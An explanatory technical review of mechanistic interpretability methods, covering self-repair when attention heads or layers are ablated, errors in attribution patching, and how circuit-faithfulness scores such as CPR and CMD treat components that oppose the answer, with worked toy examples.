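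## What removing a component shows when others compensate or cancel

The usual way to find out whether a component matters is to remove it and measure the readout. This works well if the rest of the model carries on as before, but often it doesn't. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads began to copy the right name. Of the eight strongest replacements, four already behaved much like name movers, and the others had copied both names or mainly the repeated one. (The same removal did much more damage within the proposed circuit, where the heads outside it were already out of action.)

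A removal has a direct effect, which is the change that would follow if all later components kept their original outputs. It also has an indirect effect, which comes from their reactions. An ablation measures the total:

total effect = direct effect + indirect effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Removing the head has a direct effect of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this amount self-repair and define it as total effect minus direct effect, here −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

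### Self-repair

In the task with two names, part of the repair comes from the negative heads. They suppress a name that other heads predict, so they have less to suppress once the name movers are removed. Suppose the name movers add 3.0 to the logit difference, the negative heads subtract 1.0 and the rest of the model adds 1.5, for a total of 3.5. If the negative heads subtract nothing without the name movers, removing the name movers lowers the difference by 2.0, to 1.5, although they contributed 3.0.

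McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution changed. The two negative heads, which suppressed the right name less, accounted for 39% of the total change. Backup heads attend to that name more and copy it, because the name movers' output no longer turns their attention away from it. Both changes raise the logit difference, so the total effect does not distinguish them.

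Compensation can also make an opposing head look weaker than it is. If head 10.7 no longer suppresses a word, the model still predicts that word strongly when head 11.10 acts, so head 11.10 suppresses it more. The word's logit then rises by less than head 10.7 had been lowering it.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. One layer at a time, they replaced the output of the attention or feed-forward part with its output on other prompts, and measured the logit of the token the intact model preferred. For most prompts and layers, the total drop in that logit was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose information they might need.

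In the examples McGrath and colleagues show, a later attention layer increased its contribution after an earlier one was removed, while most other attention layers hardly changed. They named the effect after the Hydra of Greek myth, which grew new heads when it lost one. Feed-forward layers that had been lowering the preferred token's logit also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two reactions together offset about 70% of the loss, so a layer with a direct contribution of 1.0 would appear to contribute only 0.3. The reaction tracked the removed layer's direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variation. Almost all of the reaction to removing that layer came from the feed-forward layers.

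Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads develop because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so something else must be able to cause self-repair.

McGrath and colleagues also describe two simple networks in which removing a component has no total effect at all. In both, the output is the component's value plus the contribution of the rest of the network. If the component's normal value is 3, the results are:

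| Network | Component | Rest of the network | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Erasure, component removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair, intact | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Self-repair, component removed | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The rest of the network changes its contribution by +3 in both cases. In the first network, it had been cancelling the component, while in the second it compensates only after the removal. A researcher who records only the output would report zero effect for both, and also for a component that does nothing.

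Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs when single heads are removed on ordinary text. They replaced each head's output with an output from unrelated text and focused on the 2% of tokens where that head had its largest direct effect. In several models, later components partly compensated for the removal of many heads in the later layers. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the loss. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and later components add 0.7 when it is removed, the logit rises by 0.2 and the supporting head looks like an opposing one.

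### Repair by rescaling

Some of this repair requires no reaction from any head or neuron, because the model's final rescaling step enlarges the remaining contributions when a removal shrinks the residual stream. Let *S* be the number by which the model divides the stream, which is proportional to the stream's length (more exactly, to the spread of its entries), and *S*′ the usually smaller number after a removal. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

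change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.3 and S/S′ is 1.03. The first term is +0.45 and the second is −0.31, so removing the head raises the logit by 0.14, even though the head supports it. A readout that compares two answers is less vulnerable, because the first term then depends on the difference between their logits. If the right answer leads by 4 and the head contributes 0.3 to that lead, removing the head reduces the lead by 0.19. This change has the right sign but is smaller than the head's contribution.

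How a head is removed affects S/S′. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, S/S′ exceeded 1 on 91% of tokens when Rushing and Nanda replaced the head's output with its output from other text, 99% when they replaced it with its average output, and 100% when they replaced it with zeros. They advise researchers to avoid zeros or to hold *S* at its original value.

They estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but this figure is rough. The share varied so much that they limited it to between 0% and 100% on each token. They acknowledge that the average could partly reflect rescaling more than making up for the head in 30% of cases and doing little in the others.

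### Neurons and layers that undo earlier work

Neurons in later feed-forward layers do some of the remaining repair. In Rushing and Nanda's example of erasure, an early component adds *x* to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7*x*. Removing the early component also removes the response, so the logit falls by 0.3*x*. When they removed one head of Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last layer often compensated for 10% of the head's direct effect. Many of the most responsive neurons had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the removal.

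Different neurons compensate on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest responders on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Researchers therefore can't identify the compensating neurons once and hold them fixed in every later experiment.

Layers also partly cancel each other's outputs when no component has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, these outputs tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite). If both outputs have the same length, the second layer cancels about 20% of the first layer's output.

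When Patrawala and colleagues strengthened or weakened a layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction accordingly. Removing a layer should therefore also remove some of the opposition to it. The pattern does not occur in GPT-2 or the Phi models, and it concerns the whole residual stream, so some of the correction may not affect a particular answer.

The measured total correctly gives the change in the readout when the component is removed. It is misleading only as a measure of what the component contributes in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda add that the problem may be tolerable in a search for circuits, which only has to separate important components from unimportant ones. A head whose effect is 100 times that of most others still stands out if repair offsets 70% of that effect. But the search can still select the wrong heads if repair is complete or affects some heads much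 more than others.

### Attention to several copies of the same information

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a kind of self-repair inside a single attention head. The head gives each position *j* in the text a score aⱼ and converts the scores into positive weights sⱼ that sum to one. It then adds up the information from all positions, weighted by sⱼ.

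Let gⱼ be how fast the readout rises as the weight sⱼ rises. A small increase in the score aⱼ raises its own weight at the rate sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) and lowers every other weight sₖ at the rate sⱼsₖ. The gradient of the readout with respect to the score is therefore

sⱼ(1 − sⱼ)gⱼ − Σ sⱼsₖgₖ,

where the sum runs over all positions *k* other than *j*. Because the weights add up to one, 1 − sⱼ is the sum of the other weights. Substituting this gives

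sⱼ Σ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ).

The gradient is a sum of differences. It shows whether position *j* is more useful than the positions that would receive its weight, and it is zero if they are all equally useful.

In Edin and colleagues' example, the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values at the three positions are 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. If the readout equals this output, the gradient of the first score is

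0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0.

Removing the first score shifts all the weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Removing the second score alone has no effect either. Removing both shifts the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0. Edin and colleagues compare this to Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad in which either of two shots would be fatal. Stopping one soldier does not save the prisoner, so testing the soldiers one at a time makes it seem that neither is responsible for the death.

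The sign can also depend on the values at other positions. If the first two values are 2 and 1 instead, the output is 1.5 and the gradient of the second score is 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 2) = −0.25. The second position has a value that raises the readout, but attending to it takes weight from a position that would raise the readout more. Removing the second score raises the output to 2.

Attribution patching relies on such gradients to credit earlier components that determine where a head attends, so those components get no credit when the gradient vanishes. Edin and colleagues' correction leaves the model's run unchanged but calculates the gradient with flatter weights. It divides all scores by a "temperature" of 2 before converting them into weights, which makes large weights smaller and small ones larger. If the weights are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and the values are still 1, 1 and 0, the formula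 gives 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0098 for the first score. With the flatter weights of 0.454, 0.454 and 0.092, it gives 0.042, more than four times as much. The third position now counts for more, which brings the gradient closer to the effect of removing both scores.

To check how common the problem is, Edin and colleagues looked at the most important 1% of attention weights in several models. They counted cases in which all the positions with appreciable weight contributed almost equally. Every input had such cases, on average between 65 and 1,200 depending on the model and the data. In these cases, removing the two highest scores together had a clearly larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. The counts depend on thresholds chosen for convenience, so they show that the problem is widespread but not how much it distorts a typical explanation.

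The correction assumes that a change earlier in the model would affect all the interchangeable scores at once. Edin and colleagues call this assumption naive. If an earlier component influences only one of the scores, the ordinary gradient correctly assigns that component little credit.

### Direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel

Self-repair is one case in which an indirect effect opposes a direct one, as when exercise burns energy but makes people hungry. When the two effects nearly cancel, actually removing the component still measures their small total correctly. Kramár and colleagues point out that attribution patching may not, because it estimates that total from two large parts. A slight error in either part can be as large as the total.

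They illustrate this with neurons in Pythia-12B that attribution patching had wrongly ranked as unimportant, on a prompt that gives a city and is to be completed with its country. For three of the worst cases, the ratios of the size of the direct effect to the size of the total effect were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77.

If the total effect is 1, a ratio of 12.2 may mean a direct effect of 12.2 and an indirect effect of −11.2. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 9% changes it to −12.2 and makes the estimated total zero. With a ratio of 0.77, the indirect effect is 0.23, and the same error changes the total by about 2%. The neuron with a ratio of 0 had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

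GradDrop, their remedy, blocks one layer at a time in the gradient calculation:

1. Choose a layer and set the gradient that passes through it to zero.
2. Estimate every component's effect without that layer's reaction.
3. Repeat this for all *L* layers.
4. Add up the absolute values of the *L* estimates and divide by L − 1.

The divisor is L − 1 because blocking a component's own layer always gives zero. Suppose a neuron in a 12-layer model has a direct effect of 5.0 and an indirect effect of −4.5 through one later layer, for a total of 0.5. If attribution patching estimates the indirect effect as −4.9, the estimated total is only 0.1. Blocking the later layer gives 5.0, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.1. The GradDrop score is (5.0 + 10 × 0.1)/11 = 0.55, which is high enough to put the neuron on the shortlist for exact testing.

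The score is unsigned and takes one backward pass per layer to compute. The benefit shrinks when researchers average over many prompts, because when a neuron's effects cancel on one prompt, they often don't cancel on another.

GradDrop can put a compensated component on the shortlist because one of its estimates leaves out the layer that compensates. But the exact test that follows again measures only a small effect for the component. Kramár and colleagues accept this because they define importance by the total effect.

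### Errors from curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace the errors of attribution patching to its linear assumption. If *δ* is the change in a component's activation and *g* is the gradient at the starting point, the exact effect is

g·δ + ½δᵀHδ + remainder.

The first term is the attribution patching estimate. The second term measures curvature, because its matrix *H* (the Hessian) describes how the gradient changes. If the first term is −0.4, the second is +0.6 and the remainder is zero, the exact effect is +0.2, so the estimate has the wrong sign.

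Zhang and Wang found that most of the curvature comes from the rest of the network rather than the component itself. For neurons, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature made them much worse.

They therefore compute the second term for the whole network, which takes one extra backward pass. Dividing its size by that of the first term gives a reliability score, which is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in the example. On 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the estimates. The flagged estimates included 89% of those that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. The score is useful for choosing which components to measure again.

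Adding the second term to the estimate usually improves it. Zhang and Wang report that it reduces the error by 72% to 90% for attention heads, but their main comparison is less favourable. That comparison measures the error on the five components with the largest effects, across fourteen combinations of model and task. The error fell by 92% in one case and by 4% to 62% in twelve others. In the remaining case, Pythia-410M on the task with two names, it rose from 22% to 47% because the change in activation was too large for a single correction. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one brought the error down to 18%.

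Such errors can make an important head in a circuit rank too low. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11, which helps detect the repeated name, ranked 7th by its exact effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4. The head's reliability score of 1.32 indicated the problem, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

The later paper *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) proposes measuring a few components exactly and using their errors to correct the estimates for the rest. This is possible because a few components account for most of the error, and each component's error is similar across prompts of the same task.

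These methods more accurately estimate the effect of removing one component, so a component with a perfect backup should still score zero. Edin and colleagues' method is meant to estimate the effect of changing several interacting parts together. This may partly explain why it estimated the effects of single heads less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks in Zhang and Wang's comparison.

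### Telling inactive, compensated and cancelled components apart

No single test distinguishes a component that does nothing from one whose effect is hidden. The table shows five simple cases with two components, X and Y. The last three columns give the change in the readout after a removal.

| Case | Direct contribution of X | Direct contribution of Y | Without X | Without Y | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
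| X and Y are inactive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y takes over when X is missing | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Y cancels whatever X adds | +2 | −2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Y opposes the answer regardless of X | +2 | −2 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| X and Y each lead a later head to the same information | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Removing X alone changes nothing in four of the five cases, and removing both components changes nothing in three. The direct contributions show activity in the middle three rows. In the last row they are zero, as they are for inactive components, and only removing both components distinguishes that row from the first.

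Comparing the joint removal with the separate ones shows whether the components react to each other:

interaction = change without both − (change without X + change without Y).

The interaction is −2 when Y takes over for X, when Y cancels whatever X adds, and when both lead to the same information. It is 0 when Y opposes the answer regardless of X, because the two effects then add up. Y's own contribution starts at zero if Y is a backup and below zero if Y is a canceller, so it can be used to distinguish them.

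The writers and cancellers that Wang found in the Pythia models in 2026 mostly fit the fourth row. In all six settings, the effect of removing both groups was within 0.09 of the sum of the effects of removing each alone. The cancellers therefore seem to oppose the right label whether or not the writers are active, unlike GPT-2 small's negative heads, which suppress less when the name movers are removed.

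Supporters and opponents can hide each other in a mixed group, as they did in Wang's, so it helps to remove all supporters and then all opponents. Single removals and direct contributions are still needed, because removing the supporters alone changes nothing if each opponent cancels one supporter.

There is therefore strong evidence that a component is inactive only if its direct contribution is near zero on individual prompts and removing it, alone or together with its possible substitutes, changes nothing. If its direct contribution is large but removing it has little effect, this suggests that other components compensate for its removal or erase its output. The next step is to find which later components' contributions change after the removal, and then to remove those components as well.

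Finding the right partners is harder for components that act only through others, because they have no direct contribution to compare. The heads of GPT-2 small alone form 10,296 pairs and far more groups of three or more. Instead of testing every group, Kramár and colleagues replace random groups and compare the average result for groups that include a component with the average for groups that don't. In the last row of the table, X makes a difference only when Y is also in the group. If each component has a one in two chance of inclusion, this comparison gives −1 for X, whereas replacing X alone gives 0. With a one in ten chance, it gives only −0.2, which is easier to miss. But a higher chance of inclusion makes the groups larger, which disrupts more of the model.

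## Whether a faithful circuit includes the parts that oppose the answer

To test a circuit, researchers remove everything outside it at once and measure how much of the readout is left, so they have to decide whether parts that oppose the answer belong inside. Wang and colleagues included the two negative name movers, which lower the right name's logit, in their circuit for the task with two names. The circuit's logit difference is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56 with these heads and 0.51 above it without them, so the readout gives little reason to prefer either version as a copy of the model. The two heads can be left out if the goal is to find only the parts that produce the right name, but they are needed to explain how the model arrives at 3.56.

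### What ACDC keeps and deletes

In an automatic search, whether the circuit includes components that oppose the answer depends on the objective, the quantity the search is designed to preserve. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which works back from the output, patching edges one by one. It permanently deletes every edge whose replacement worsens the objective by less than a threshold τ.

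Suppose the objective is a high logit difference. Deleting an edge that contributes +2 costs 2, so the edge stays if τ is below 2. Deleting an edge that contributes −2 raises the logit difference, so the cost is −2. That is below any positive threshold, so ACDC always deletes the edge. This matches what Conmy and colleagues found: with logit difference as the objective, the negative name movers did not appear at any threshold. (Barez and colleagues describe a version of ACDC that judges edges by the absolute change. Conmy and colleagues tried such a rule, but on this task it recovered the hand-found circuit less well than the one-sided rule did.)

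Their preferred objective was a low Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output probabilities of the model and the circuit. Divergence grows whichever way the probabilities move, so deleting an opposing edge now increases it too. The increase can still be smaller than the one from deleting an equally strong supporting edge. If only two names are possible and the right one leads by 3 logits, the model gives it a probability of 95%. Deleting an edge that contributes +1 lowers this to 88%, a divergence of 0.031. Deleting an edge that contributes −1 raises it to 98%, a divergence of 0.017. With a threshold of 0.02, the first edge would stay in the circuit and the second would be deleted.

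This asymmetry may partly explain the results with divergence. At a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads, all from the hand-found circuit of 26, but none were negative name movers. The negative name movers appeared when the researchers lowered the threshold to about a fourteenth of that value. The circuit then had 443 of the model's 32,923 edges and included several heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. Some of these extra heads may belong in the circuit, since Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that hand-found circuits can be incomplete.

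The objective affected the rest of the circuit too. Conmy and colleagues measured how well each search separated the edges of the hand-found circuit from all others, on a scale where 1 is perfect. ACDC scored 0.87 with divergence and 0.59 with logit difference. They also adapted Michel and colleagues' head importance score, which takes absolute values, and this method scored 0.79 with divergence and 0.84 with logit difference. An unsigned score can keep opposing edges with either objective, which may be one reason its result did not drop with logit difference.

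Maximizing the logit difference can also produce circuits that outperform the model. Some small circuits had logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model on the same prompts. Conmy and colleagues found that trying to match the model's value instead was unstable, because the result depends on the order in which the search considers the edges. Suppose the model's value is 3 and the circuit has reached 5 because the search has deleted some opposing edges. Deleting a supporting edge worth 2 would bring the circuit back to 3, so the search deletes it. It would have kept the same edge if the circuit had been at 3. During one run of an early version, the logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0.

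### Faithfulness and two ways to score it

Faithfulness compares a circuit with both the full model and an empty circuit, in which every component has a replacement value. If *m* is the readout, then

f = [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(model) − m(empty)].

Faithfulness is 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for the full model. The formula also allows a circuit to score above 1 or below 0.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that study the insides of language models, pointed out that researchers use faithfulness for two different purposes. Some want the parts that help the model perform a task. Others want every part with a measurable effect, whether it helps or harms. Mueller and colleagues consider both purposes valid and defined a score for each. Both scores cover circuits of many sizes, so that no single choice of size decides the result. If C_k is the circuit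 that contains a share *k* of the model's edges, the scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk.

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best. The benchmark builds circuits by adding edges in order of their signed scores for CPR and their absolute scores for CMD.

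A toy model shows how much the order matters. It has five edges, which contribute +6, −5, +4, −3 and +1. A circuit's readout is the sum of its edges' contributions, so the full model has a readout of 3 and the empty circuit has a readout of 0.

| Edges kept | Added by signed rank | Readout | Faithfulness | Added by absolute rank | Readout | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6 | 6 | 2.00 | +6 | 6 | 2.00 |
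| 2 | +4 | 10 | 3.33 | −5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | +1 | 11 | 3.67 | +4 | 5 | 1.67 |
| 4 | −3 | 8 | 2.67 | −3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 5 | −5 | 3 | 1.00 | +1 | 3 | 1.00 |

With two edges, the signed ranking gives a circuit that prefers the right answer more than three times as strongly as the model does. The absolute ranking gives one that reproduces a third of the model's preference. If all five sizes count equally, the areas become simple averages:

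| Ranking | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 2.53 | 1.53 |
| Absolute | 1.13 | 0.53 |

Each ranking does better on the score the benchmark uses it for. The signed ranking adds opposing edges only after all the supporting edges, which raises CPR but takes the circuit's value far from the model's. The absolute ranking alternates between supporting and opposing edges here, so its circuits stay closer to the model's value.

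### Results on the benchmark

Mueller and colleagues tested four models, from GPT-2 small to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on arithmetic, two kinds of multiple-choice questions, and the task with two names. They reported results for eleven combinations of model and task, and the table gives the range across them for four ways of scoring edges.

| Edge scores | CMD (0 is best) | CPR (higher is better) |
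|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.68 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Attribution patching | 0.01 to 0.18 | 0.26 to 1.49 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.00 to 0.22 | 0.98 to 3.20 |
| Information flow routes | 0.22 to 0.83 | 0.09 to 0.89 |

The third method averages the gradient over several steps between the second prompt and the original one, which makes the estimates depend less on the gradient at a single point. It did best overall on both scores.

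The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to 100%, and joins the points with straight lines. The full model, whose faithfulness is always 1, carries a quarter of the weight in the scores. A ranking whose circuits reproduce nothing until they contain every edge would therefore get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, which are the random scores for GPT-2 small on the task with two names. Circuits with at least 20% of the edges carry 85% of the weight, and those with 2% or less carry about 3%. The scores therefore depend little on circuits as small as the one with 443 edges, which has 1.3% of the model's edges.

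Information flow routes were worse than random on both benchmark scores in three of the eleven combinations, and better by no more than 0.03 in two others. Mueller and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as significantly better than random in most cases. The scores the method assigns cannot be negative, so the signed and absolute rankings are the same, and both benchmark scores should describe the same circuits. In that case, CPR and CMD add up to exactly 1 unless some circuit's readout exceeds the model's. They added up to 1 in nine of the eleven combinations, so the circuits in those nine reproduced too little of the readout rather than too much.

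The missing sign is one possible cause of the poor result, since the method gives no credit to a vector that points against the sum. The method also does not use the second prompt or measure any effect on the readout, and the benchmark does not separate these causes.

The highest CPR in the table, 3.20, comes from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the task with two names. The full model has a faithfulness of 1 and accounts for a quarter of the weight, so the smaller circuits must have averaged about 3.9. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) report 5.6 for the same model and task in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, using the same kind of edge scores and a standard greedy procedure for building the circuit. A later overview by Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, lists values of about 3 for comparable methods, so the exact figure depends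 on the implementation. All these values mean that the circuits preferred the right name much more strongly than the full model does.

A CPR of 5.6 is a good result if the goal is to find the parts that support the answer. But CPR is hard to defend as a measure of how well a circuit explains the model, because a circuit that matched the model perfectly at every size would score only 1.

Measuring the effect of each edge exactly did not guarantee a good circuit. Activation patching of every edge gave an excellent CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 small on the task with two names, but 0.49 for a small Qwen model on the same task. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. The method is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many together.

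### Does CMD punish correct detection?

Edin and colleagues object that CMD penalizes a method for correctly detecting a strong opposing edge. The method gives the edge a high absolute score, so the edge enters the circuit early, lowers faithfulness and raises CMD.

Edin and colleagues had reason to examine the two scores because of their own results. Their full method, which combines the flatter attention weights with two other changes to the gradient calculation, had the highest CPR in ten of the eleven combinations. Its CPR averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for attribution patching with integrated gradients, but the two methods were about equal on CMD. The researchers suggest that their method may be better at telling supporting edges from opposing ones, a distinction that CMD ignores.

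The objection does not hold in the toy model. Suppose one method finds all five contributions correctly, while another finds the supporting edges but scores both opposing edges zero. The first has a CMD of 0.53. The second adds +6, +4 and +1 before any opposing edge, so its CMD is at least 1.40. Detecting the opposing edges lowers faithfulness, but from values far above 1, which brings the circuit closer to the model.

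A different set of edges reverses the result. Let the contributions be −5, +2, +2, +2 and +2, which also add up to 3.

| Edges kept | Faithfulness if the method detects −5 | Faithfulness if it scores −5 as zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | −1.00 | 1.33 |
| 3 | −0.33 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **CMD** | **1.33** | **0.67** |

Here the correct method scores twice as badly as the one that missed the strongest edge in the model. The objection therefore holds when a few strong edges oppose the answer and many weak ones support it, because ranking by size then adds the opposing edges to the circuit before the supporting edges that outweigh them. CMD is fairer when strong edges of both signs alternate, as in the first example.

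The other part of the objection, that CMD ignores signs, holds in every case. If a method reported all five original contributions with reversed signs, the ranking by absolute value and the CMD would not change, but CPR would fall from 2.53 to −1.33.

CPR is limited too, because it can show that a method confuses opposition with support but hardly shows whether the method detected the opposition at all. A method that gave both opposing edges a score of zero would have a CPR of 2.40 or 2.53, depending on which of them came first, compared with 2.53 for the correct scores.

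### Edges whose sign is uncertain

Both rankings depend on each edge having a definite score. When Nikankin and colleagues recalculated the scores on ten random samples of the training prompts, some edges were positive in some samples and negative in others. These made up 9.1% of the edges they considered in GPT-2 small on the task with two names, and 6.5% in the Qwen model on multiple-choice questions.

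They tried three changes to the way a circuit is built from such scores:

- **Filtering.** They dropped edges whose average score over the ten samples was not clearly positive or negative.
- **A minimum share of positive edges.** With a share of 0.6 and room for ten edges, for example, they first chose the six highest positive scores and then the four largest remaining scores of either sign.
- **Joint selection.** The usual greedy procedure works backwards from the output and adds one edge at a time. They replaced it with an optimization that chooses all the edges together, so that the total score is as high as possible and the circuit stays connected.

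The second change addresses a problem similar to the one Edin and colleagues describe. Nikankin and colleagues observed that ranking by absolute score can select too many negative edges and make the circuit less faithful. No single share worked in every case. On the task with two names, a share of at least 0.6 gave the better CMD for GPT-2 small, while 0.55 or less was better for the Gemma model.

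The final test combined joint selection with the minimum share for CMD, and with filtering for CPR. Each combination beat the greedy procedure in four of six cases and lost in the other two. The improvements in CMD were tiny, at most 0.003. The largest improvement in CPR was from 2.27 to 2.51.

Filtering on its own raised CPR in all six cases on the validation data, but it made CMD worse in four. For the Qwen model on the task with two names, CMD rose from 0.03 to 0.28. An edge with an uncertain sign may be noise, or it may help on some prompts and harm on others, like the head that always favours "he". Dropping edges of the second kind removes something the model uses. Arad and colleagues similarly say that the filter may suppress parts with strong but inconsistent effects, although they think this could also make a circuit behave more like the whole model.

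The filter is less strict than it appears because Nikankin and colleagues use an interval that is about three times too narrow. They divide the spread of an edge's average scores by the square root of the number of samples, but the spread of averages over random samples already measures their uncertainty. Drawing more samples from the same prompts would narrow the interval further without adding any information.

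Three teams submitted methods to the circuit track of the shared task, and different methods led on the two scores. Arad and colleagues single out the submission of Nikankin and colleagues for its CMD, and a method that averages several kinds of edge scores for its CPR. However, on multiple-choice questions with the Llama model, Nikankin and colleagues' submission did worse than ordinary attribution patching with integrated gradients, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.14.

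### Heads that rank too low

An edge can also drop out of a circuit because its score is small, whatever its sign. Edge attribution gives low scores to the S-inhibition heads, which support the right name by steering the attention of the name movers. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, found that the method drops some of these heads when the circuit has to be small.

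Their remedy first uses attribution to discard only the least important edges, with a threshold low enough to keep the S-inhibition heads. It then applies edge pruning, which learns which of the remaining edges to keep by matching the circuit's predictions as closely as possible to the model's. Because pruning evaluates many edges together, it can detect heads that matter only through their effect on other heads. The final circuit contained all four S-inhibition heads.

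| Method, with about 94% of edges removed | Logit difference | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution alone | 3.13 | 4 seconds |
| Pruning alone | 3.48 | 2,921 seconds |
| Attribution, then pruning | 3.42 | 1,579 seconds |

Gu and colleagues treat a higher logit difference as better. This works here because all three values are below the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured for the full model. Above that value, a circuit would score better under the same rule if it left out its negative heads. The experiment covers only GPT-2 small and one task.

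Loosening the threshold can bring a supporting head with a small score into the circuit, but this remedy does not transfer directly to negative name movers. Under a one-sided objective, no threshold will include an opposing head, however large its effect.

O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, avoided the problem by not measuring effects on the answer. They used five prompts with two names and five with a third name, which leaves no right answer. They trained a small network to compress the attention heads' outputs, then labelled each output with the feature most active in its compressed form. They counted a head as part of the circuit if many of its labels occurred only on the prompts with a right answer.

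This method found the negative name movers because a head can behave differently on the task whether it helps or harms the answer. For the same reason, its scores do not show which heads oppose the answer. A head may also behave differently without affecting the answer. In their tests, O'Neill and Bui chose the cut-off that gave the circuit closest to the one found by hand. A new task has no hand-found circuit to compare against, though almost the same cut-off was best for the two tasks.

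Measurements of the same circuit can differ on whether it exceeds the full model. For the hand-found circuit, O'Neill and Bui report a logit difference of 4.11, compared with 3.55 for the full model, while Conmy and colleagues report 3.24 for the circuit and 4.11 for the model. The two teams used different prompts. They also removed the rest of the model differently. O'Neill and Bui replaced the outputs of whole attention heads outside the circuit, whereas Conmy and colleagues replaced individual edges. Whether a faithfulness value is above or below 1 therefore depends on both the circuit and the method used to remove everything else.

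### Evidence that could decide between the scores

The choice depends partly on the purpose of the explanation, and no experiment can settle that part. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding what encourages a behaviour, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including unwanted behaviour. Even for the second purpose, it is an open question whether a circuit with a better CMD explains the mechanism better.

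A faithful circuit may omit parts that oppose the answer, as the toy model shows. The two-edge circuit closest to the model consists of +6 and −3, and it has a readout of exactly 3 and a faithfulness of 1. It omits −5 and +4, the second and third strongest edges, and seems perfect only because the omitted contributions (−5, +4 and +1) cancel. Some researchers also check a circuit by removing it and measuring what the rest of the model can still do. The circuit passes that check too, because the rest of the model has a readout of 0.

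Interventions that played no part in the search can reveal the error. Suppose that one halves every supporting edge, both in the model and in each circuit:

| Edges | Faithfulness | Original readout | Readout with support halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1.00 | 3 | −2.5 |
| +6 and −3 | 1.00 | 3 | 0 |
| +6 and −5 | 0.33 | 1 | −2 |
| +6 and +4 | 3.33 | 10 | 5 |

The model now prefers the wrong answer. The circuit with only supporting edges does not predict this at all, and the one with perfect faithfulness predicts a tie. The circuit with a faithfulness of 0.33 comes closest because it includes the strongest edge on each side. Both benchmark scores use only one kind of intervention, replacing everything outside the circuit. Researchers could also weaken or remove parts inside the circuit to test whether CPR or CMD is better at selecting circuits that predict the model's response.

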